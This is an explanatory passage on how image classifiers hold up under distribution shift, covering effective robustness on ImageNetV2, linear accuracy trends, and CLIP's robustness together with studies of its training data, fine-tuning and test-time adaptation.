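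They also defined relative robustness, which compares a model trained with a new method to the same model without it:

relative robustness = new accuracy with the method − new accuracy without it

A method needs to do well on both measures to be useful. Suppose a training method lowers ResNet-152's accuracy from 78.3% to 76% on the original test set and from 67% to 66% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' formula for ordinary axes predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2%, so the model's effective robustness is 1.8 points. But its relative robustness is −1 point, and the standard ResNet-152 is more accurate on both test sets.

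Effective robustness compares a model with the trend across other models, so a model that scores zero can still be fragile. PNASNet's accuracy fell 10.7 points on ImageNetV2, but it was within half a point of the trend line because other networks lost about as much. Taori and colleagues therefore also looked at the remaining drop, and argued that an ideal classifier should have almost none, since trained people did about equally well on both ImageNet test sets.

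### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which required about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much larger datasets. The conditions included natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and synthetic shifts made by adding noise, blur, simulated weather, artistic styles or adversarial changes to existing images.

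Models' accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted their accuracy on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet well. ImageNet-A was the exception, with a trend that bent sharply at ResNet-50. Most robustness methods left models on or near the linear trend. Among the more accurate models, nearly all of those clearly above the trend had trained on much more data, but extra data did not always help.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
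|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Images from 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

EfficientNet-L2 was the researchers' best example of a reduced drop. The trend predicted that it would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but it lost 7.5. That drop is only about an eighth smaller than predicted, even though the model was trained on hundreds of times as many images as the standard training set contains.

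More images of the same kind did not improve effective robustness. When the researchers trained networks on fractions of ImageNet's training images, from half down to 1/32, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line. Training on fewer classes had the same result. This suggests that the benefit of the larger collections came from their variety, although the researchers could not rule out that size starts to matter only in collections larger than ImageNet.

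### Synthetic shifts and natural shifts

Researchers often test robustness with synthetic shifts because they are easy to make and to define exactly. These tests could replace the slow work of collecting new images if networks that handle noise and blur well also handled new photographs well, but Taori and colleagues found little evidence that they do. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to image corruptions was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05.

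The ImageNetV2 correlations would probably be low even if the two kinds of robustness were related, because most models were within a point or two of the line and the sampling error in each score is about half a point with 10,000 images. The researchers reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts, though. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on them did not make models much more robust to new datasets.

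Video frames gave a different result. Taori and colleagues used two sets of short video clips and scored each model on its worst frame among about 20 that looked nearly the same to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. This makes some sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an attacked image and its original. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy from frame to frame but were less accurate to begin with, so ordinary networks still got more of the worst frames right.

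Results differed again on images that are not ordinary photographs, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and the paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes in ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R, models trained on extra data were up to 29.1 points above the trend. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached 11.2 points above it without extra data. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without that training. Whether a method improves robustness therefore depends on the test images, since the same kind of training can help with cartoons without helping with new Flickr photographs.

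### Other datasets and exceptions

For *Accuracy on the Line*, researchers trained more than 3,000 models to find out how common such lines are. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The table gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains on probit axes. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

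| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet pictures of the same classes) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated household objects | Same objects, different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
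| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, its settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. The older methods lay on the same lines as the neural networks.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models detect breast cancer. The new images come from a hospital that the training set doesn't include, where staff stain and scan tissue differently. Accuracy on the original hospitals was almost useless for choosing between models, because those with 95% accuracy there scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

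Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to each pixel, where R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as the CIFAR-10 images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93.

They had predicted this from a simple mathematical model. It has two classes of data points in d dimensions, each scattered evenly in all directions around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the scatter by γ, and moves the centres a little in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the classes, they proved that

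Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The random movement hardly matters when there are many dimensions, because it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses.

The proof also shows when the linear trend can fail. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose the worst direction for each, so the movement is no longer random. Extra training data can contain information about the shift, which can lift a classifier above the line. If the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size, as plain pixel noise does, there may be no linear trend.

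Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 did better on both the old and new CIFAR-10 images but followed the same linear trend as other models. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different linear trend, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the fixed wildlife cameras do.

The researchers also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10, restricting their answers to the ten classes. These networks formed a separate line with a smaller drop on CIFAR-10.2, the second reproduction of CIFAR-10, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training or tuning on CIFAR-10. Since these networks had not been developed for CIFAR-10, the rest of the drop can't come from tuning on its test set, and the new images must be somewhat harder for such networks in general.

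### How general the line is

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that it is unsafe for developers to concentrate on the original test set, because models that are more accurate on it can be less accurate on new data. This happens when models rely on spurious clues, which go with a class in the training data but mislead elsewhere. For example, if the original photographs showed cows on grass and the new ones showed cows on sand, a model that relied more on grass would be more accurate on the original photographs and less accurate on the new ones.

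They found such a trade-off in Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the training data, using ten random starting points for each network. They also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features of the images. Within nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was faint among the ordinary classifiers and obvious among the deliberately varied ones. It disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten networks together and included only the ordinary classifiers after ten passes. They concluded that earlier studies could have missed such patterns by testing too narrow a range of models.

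Teney and colleagues also found trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. This shows that accuracy on shifted data doesn't always rise with original accuracy, but it doesn't cast doubt on the trend for ImageNetV2. They placed ImageNetV2 among the mildest shifts, where they expect original accuracy to be a good guide. They expect trade-offs under larger shifts, where more of the clues that a model has learned become misleading.

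A developer therefore needs to know whether the line holds for a particular shift, which normally requires labelled images. Baek and colleagues found a way to check without labels by measuring agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. When networks' accuracies on old and new images form a line, the agreements between pairs of networks also form a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

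| New test set | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.996 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 |

A developer can fit a line to the agreements and use it to predict accuracy. For ResNet-152, the agreement line predicts 68.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2, while Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. Where the agreements formed a clear line, Baek and colleagues' predictions were typically within two percentage points of the true accuracy. On Camelyon17 the agreements were scattered, which would give a developer reason not to trust the prediction.

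The method works only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on new data, reports that these methods fail on datasets whose groups of images have strong spurious clues.

Olawale Salaudeen, who had earlier built ImageNot with Moritz Hardt, questioned the benchmarks themselves. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular tests of robustness show a rising line because their shifts are too mild to make spurious clues harmful. Such benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on these clues, although many researchers use them for this.

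This criticism applies less to ImageNetV2 than to tests designed to expose spurious clues. Recht and colleagues were trying to reproduce ImageNet, so they had no reason to make the clues in ImageNetV2 misleading. But a network that relied on spurious clues could do well on both test sets, so the linear trend doesn't show that networks avoid such clues.

A rising line across a whole test set can also hide groups of images on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found them in several. Some groups contained over half of the new test images. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical example in which some of the best models for chest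 X-rays at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

The researchers searched for images on which better models fail and would have found some by chance, so the size of a group is weaker evidence than it seems. But they report that the images within a group have related content, which chance would not easily produce.

### Effective robustness as a ratio

At least one paper uses the term "effective robustness" for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) divides new accuracy by original accuracy, which gives the fraction of its accuracy that a model keeps under the shift. Computing this ratio does not require fitting a trend across many other models.

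But the ratio of new to original accuracy usually rises with original accuracy, even for models exactly on the line. On ImageNetV2, it is 0.87 for PNASNet (72.2/82.9) and 0.78 for AlexNet (44.0/56.5). PNASNet is clearly better by this ratio, although both models are close to the trend and so neither is notably robust by Taori and colleagues' definition.

The choice of definition can reverse a result. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy which parts of an image another network relates to one another, then tested them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Across 15 training runs, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. Robustness measured as distance from a fitted trend fell with longer training, with a correlation between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models Ponnock used to fit the trend. The longer-trained networks classified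 more of the new images correctly, but they gained less than the trend predicted from their improvement on the original images.

Ponnock reports both results and bases the main conclusions on networks with nearly equal original accuracy, which the two definitions rank in the same order. The fitted trends are also uncertain because they are based on at most 24 models, with original accuracies between about 82% and 89%. Andreassen and colleagues had earlier found that pretrained networks lose effective robustness during further training on a new task. They measured effective robustness as distance from the trend, and by that measure Ponnock's networks declined too, even though their ratio rose.

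## Models trained on images and text from the web

Before 2021, hardly any method had lifted ImageNet models above the linear trend on ImageNetV2. The models with extra training data that Taori and colleagues tested were typically one or two points above it, and some were not above it. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web. It scored about six points above the trend without any training on ImageNet's labelled images. Researchers have since disputed whether such models generalise better or were simply trained on more images like those in the new test sets.

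### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the public web and the accompanying text, without sorting the images into classes. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 terms, mainly words common in the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term so that popular subjects would not dominate.

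CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

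Each training step uses 32,768 image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) for image i is:

loss_i = −ln[exp(t·s_ii) / Σ_j exp(t·s_ij)]

Training also adjusts the multiplier t. The loss is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the other 32,767 captions. A second loss is small when each caption matches its own image much better than the other images, and training reduces the average of the two. This average is called a contrastive loss because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, but the contrastive method reached the same ImageNet accuracy with far less training.

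The trained model can then do zero-shot classification, matching images to written class names without training on the benchmark's labelled images. The researchers put each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into phrases such as "a photo of a school bus" and computed the phrases' vectors. CLIP chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "school bus" and 0.25 to "fire engine". With t at its maximum of 100, the scores are 30 and 25, so CLIP rates "school bus" e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as "fire engine".

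The best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly in this way. An earlier zero-shot system, Visual N-Grams, scored 11.5%. Although CLIP is zero-shot, its developers repeatedly checked its validation scores on the benchmarks while designing it. Some adaptive overfitting is possible, but it cannot be large if CLIP is similarly accurate on new images.

### Results on the five test sets

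Radford and colleagues compared the strongest version of CLIP, a large vision transformer that takes images 336 pixels wide, with a ResNet-101 that has exactly the same accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's scores differ between studies partly because it comes in several sizes.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
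| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

With accuracy averaged over these five test sets and two sets of video frames, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new images.

The gain on ImageNetV2 is much smaller than the others. One reason is that there was less to gain, because ResNet-101 loses only 11.9 points there. But CLIP also closed a smaller share of the gap. It still loses 6.1 points on ImageNetV2, so it removed about half of ResNet-101's drop. On ImageNet-Sketch, which covers the same 1,000 classes, the drop shrank from 51 points to 16, a reduction of more than two thirds. (The other three sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so their gaps need a separate ImageNet score for those classes.)

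The large gains on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have explanations that do not apply to ImageNetV2. The web has many drawings, paintings and cartoons like those in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while ImageNet has few because the people who selected its images were looking for real objects. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-101 starts near zero because the researchers kept only photographs that the similar ResNet-50 misclassified. A model that makes different errors can score much higher on ImageNet-A without being more accurate on photographs in general.

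ImageNetV2 images differ from the originals mainly in being slightly less obvious examples of their classes. The set contains no drawings or images chosen with a classifier, but many of its images show several objects and have only one recorded label. A model cannot learn from web data which of two visible objects the label names, so some of the remaining six points may be impossible for any model to recover. Trained people lost less than one point on multi-label accuracy, which credits either object, but CLIP's figures here are for ordinary top-1 accuracy.

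CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2 is still unusually large. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to 50 networks predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 64.3% for a network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, which is exactly what ResNet-101 scored. CLIP's effective robustness, its accuracy above that prediction, is therefore 5.8 points.

### What caused the gain

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so this comparison could not show which difference mattered. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, training with captions, testing with written class names, and the contrastive loss.

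They ruled out the number of images as an explanation because Taori and colleagues had shown that networks trained on only part of a dataset stay on the same trend line. A larger dataset of the same kind would therefore raise CLIP's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a dataset of images with both captions and class labels, to isolate the effect of captions. Many of ImageNet's training images came from Flickr, and an old ImageNet release listed their web addresses, so the researchers could recover the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. The dataset has 463,622 images, over a third of the ImageNet training set. The class name appears in the text for 94% of them.

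They then trained a small CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. Both followed roughly the same trend on the new test sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. When they started from OpenAI's text network, which had been trained on 400 million captions, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not. Training on captions instead of labels therefore did not make a model more robust when the images were the same.

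The opposite experiment kept the web images and removed most of the language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, lie above the ImageNet trend. Fang and colleagues started with a vision transformer trained on these photographs without their captions, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same. They then trained it further as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new test sets. A CLIP model that used all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

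The wording of the class names made no real difference either. In over a hundred tests, the researchers varied the synonyms and the phrases around them, and even added random words. Some versions had higher effective robustness, but only because they were much less accurate. For example, based on the scores above, guessing at random on a third of all images would lower CLIP's accuracy to about 50.8% on ImageNet and 46.7% on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts only 38.6% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness would rise from 5.8 to 8.1 points.

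Finally, Fang and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet's images with several contrastive or related methods, and found little or no effective robustness. That left the kind of training images as the main cause. Captions still helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

Most of this evidence comes from models far weaker than OpenAI's. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions, for example, reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The conclusion depends on the trend lines for weak models extending to strong ones, as they mostly have in published comparisons so far.

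### Combining sources of web data

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained separate CLIP models on six sources, each with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs. The sources were Flickr (YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock photograph site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, Conceptual Captions and LAION.

No source was best on every test. Shutterstock produced the most accurate models on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit produced the most robust ones on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, Shutterstock and the two general collections did much better than the rest. On ImageNetV2, however, models from all six sources fell on nearly the same line, so whatever improves web-trained models on that test must be common to very different parts of the web.

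Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million image-text pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting trend line lay between those of the two sources, so mixing them did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's trend line to the other's.

They explained this with a simplified problem in which a classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary. The training data and each test set have their own direction θ, along which the two classes differ, and each test set has a signal-to-noise measure ρ, which is higher when its classes are easier to separate. With accuracies on the probit scale, models trained on data with direction θ lie on a line with the slope:

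slope = [cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁]

Here cos(θ₁, θ) is the cosine of the angle between the original test set's direction and the training data's direction, and cos(θ₂, θ) is the same quantity for the new test set. The amount of training data cancels out, which fits the finding that adding more of the same data moves a model along the line but not off it.

For example, suppose the two test sets are equally noisy and their directions are 60 degrees apart. Training data that match the original test set exactly give a slope of cos 60°/cos 0°, or 0.5. Data halfway between the two test sets give a slope of 1, so models trained on them lose no accuracy. An equal mixture of the two kinds of training data has a direction 15 degrees from that of the original test set and a slope of cos 45°/cos 15°, or about 0.73, which is between the slopes of its two sources.

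These results suggest that variety alone does not make models robust, since adding another source helps only if it is better suited to the new images than the data already in use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommended testing each source separately and selecting data carefully. LAION's makers had selected data crudely, using OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3. In the simplified problem, filtering data with a more robust model always makes the newly trained model more robust.

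### Training on ImageNet afterwards

Developers usually fine-tune a general model by training it further on labelled images for their task. Radford and colleagues tried this with CLIP by fitting a new last layer to ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. But accuracy fell on the other four test sets, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

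*CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, presents this as support for a "cheating hypothesis". It compares ordinary ImageNet models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. Such a student learns the habits of one exam, which is different from adaptive overfitting, where people tune models on the test images themselves. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 new photographs in ImageNetV2 by 5.8 points, which supports this distinction, because fitting the model only to the official validation images would not have produced that gain.

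Fine-tuning removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The fine-tuned model scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNetV2, close to the 75.4% that Baek and colleagues' line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. Less training had a milder effect. With 16 labelled images per class, CLIP matched its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but was less accurate on the new test sets.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to avoid most of this loss. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the adjustable numbers of the model before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for all the numbers in the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those in the fine-tuned one, the new model uses:

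θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The researchers recommended α = 0.5 when a developer has no reason to choose another value.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
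| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than both of the models it was averaged from on every test set in the table. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method also raised accuracy on the reproductions of CIFAR-10, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-10.2. The ObjectNet scores in the table are lower than in Radford and colleagues' comparison mainly because Wortsman and colleagues used ImageNet's class names. Using ObjectNet's own names adds 2.3 points.

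Averaging two unrelated networks in this way normally produces one that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and apparently does not change the weights so much that their average fails. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on the new test sets and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the more accurate model had more influence on the combined prediction in each case.

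Ordinary fine-tuning is also risky because the damage may not show up in ImageNet accuracy. In one test, two learning rates gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the new test sets differed by up to 8 points. A developer who compared only ImageNet scores could easily pick the worse learning rate.

In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used eight test sets related to ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They fine-tuned models on each set separately and measured how accuracy changed on the other seven. All the models had already been trained on ImageNet, some of them after training on larger collections. Hwang and colleagues acknowledged that ObjectNet's makers intended it only for testing.

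Before the extra fine-tuning, a model that had first trained on two billion LAION images was generally the most accurate. Its web training still helped greatly with the drawings in ImageNet-R, where it scored 68.8%, compared with 38.0% for a model trained only on ImageNet. But the web training no longer gave it an advantage on the new Flickr photographs in ImageNetV2 beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicted. It scored 75.6% there, which matches the prediction of Baek and colleagues' line for a model with 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

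After fine-tuning on a small dataset, the models with the richest pre-training could end up the least robust. Hwang and colleagues concluded that the strongest general model is not always the best starting point for a specialised one. The result depends on the fine-tuning method, however, and training only the last layer best preserved the LAION model's robustness.

### A baseline with two test sets

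All these measurements of effective robustness use ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, even for models that were not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues argued in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that this makes web-trained models look more robust than they are.

They demonstrated the problem with a second test set, made from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC were mostly above models trained on ImageNet. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on the YFCC test set, the order reversed, so each group looked robust when the baseline test set came from the other group's data.

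This happens because every model does relatively badly on a test set that does not match its training data. A model trained on YFCC has not learned ImageNet's mix of pictures and labelling habits, so its ImageNet score is lower than its general ability would suggest. The trend therefore predicts a low score on ImageNetV2, and the model easily exceeds that prediction.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted new accuracy from both scores at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two baseline test sets, the prediction β satisfies:

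logit(β) = a·logit(x) + b·logit(y) + c

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants a, b and c come from fitting a plane to about a hundred models trained on ImageNet, on web data or on mixtures of the two. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy lies above or below the plane. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, for models trained only on web data.

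| New test set | YFCC models, one baseline | YFCC models, two baselines | LAION models, one baseline | LAION models, two baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Adding a second baseline improves any fit at least slightly, so a smaller average effective robustness on these models is weak evidence by itself. But the plane also made better predictions for zero-shot CLIP models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. For stronger CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

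The argument is most convincing for ImageNetV2. The plane predicted accuracy there to within about half a point on average, and the advantage of web-trained models disappeared. The argument would also explain why Nguyen and colleagues' six sources all gave the same line on ImageNetV2, since none of the six is ImageNet.

The argument is less clear for drawings. A test set sampled from LAION presumably contains some drawings and cartoons, so a model that handles them well will score higher on the baseline too. Correcting for that baseline removes some of the benefit of training on a broad collection, a benefit developers want. Shi and colleagues also acknowledged that their method requires knowing what each model trained on. It therefore cannot settle the matter for OpenAI's CLIP, whose training images are private.

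The correction also does not change any model's accuracy. CLIP still classifies 5.8% more of the ImageNetV2 photographs correctly than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score. Shi and colleagues' result means that CLIP-like models do about as well on new images as one would expect from their accuracy on familiar images from ImageNet and the web combined.

### Test images and their lookalikes in the training data

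The hundreds of millions of web images used to train a model may include some of the test images, or others very like them. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of the images in 35 test collections, and found them for an average of 3.2% of a collection's images. Removing these images from the tests rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest change was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. None of ObjectNet's images had a near-copy, because they were newer than CLIP's training data.

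Training images can also closely resemble test images without being copies. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed from LAION the images most similar to those in the new test sets, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP models trained on the remaining data did worse on some of the test sets, but their overall accuracy stayed high, so these similar images explain only part of CLIP's performance.

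That experiment left many less similar drawings and paintings in the training data. In a 2025 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead removed whole styles, separating LAION's natural photographs from its drawings, paintings and other renditions. They found that much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having seen renditions in training. CLIP had learned to recognise drawings from photographs alone far less well than its scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch suggested. Exposure to renditions cannot explain its gains on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs.

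Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, according to OpenAI. Such images are rare in CLIP's training data, and Radford and colleagues found no copies of MNIST's images there. LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s that Yadav and Bottou retrained on MNIST, gets more than 99% right.

Like ImageNet models, CLIP can rely on misleading clues. For the CounterAnimal test set, Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted wildlife photographs by background. For each animal, they compared a background on which CLIP did well with one on which it did worse, such as snow and grass for polar bears. CLIP models lost a good deal of accuracy on the harder backgrounds, more than models trained on ImageNet did. Larger networks and better-filtered training data reduced the drop, but more data of the same kind did not.

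The comparison with ImageNet models has the same problem as ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds based on a CLIP model's results, so CLIP models were bound to do worse on the hard ones. The experiment shows that CLIP has learned to use backgrounds as evidence, but not that it does so more than other models. Someone could build a similar test from backgrounds that lower the accuracy of ImageNet models.

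### Adapting during the test, and newer models

Some researchers try to improve CLIP during testing by adjusting it to each unlabelled image or to the images it has already classified. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods on a medium-sized version of CLIP. The table shows the unadapted model and three of the more successful methods.

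| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 66.7% | 60.9% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| ZERO: takes a vote over altered copies of the image | 68.9% | 63.3% | 56.1% | 76.7% | 47.7% |
| DoTA: keeps running statistics on earlier test images | 70.7% | 63.7% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 50.3% |
| TPS: adjusts the class vectors for each image | 70.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% |

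The methods raised accuracy by about three points on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet, so the drop between the two stayed at around six or seven points. Accuracy rose most on ImageNet-A. Even ZERO, which leaves the model unchanged and only keeps the most confident answers across altered copies of an image, added eight points. This fits Taesiri and colleagues' finding that many ImageNet-A errors disappear with a different crop. Huang and colleagues found that adding more altered copies helped about as much as many extra rounds of adjustment, which took far longer.

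The model still did poorly on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. Its average accuracy was 25.5% without adaptation, and none of the methods reached 31%. The web has plenty of drawings but apparently too few badly corrupted photographs to make this version of CLIP reliable on them.

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion images without captions. With a last layer trained on ImageNet's labels, it reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and Meta reported results comparable to those of the best caption-trained models. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that a model can become robust without learning from language.

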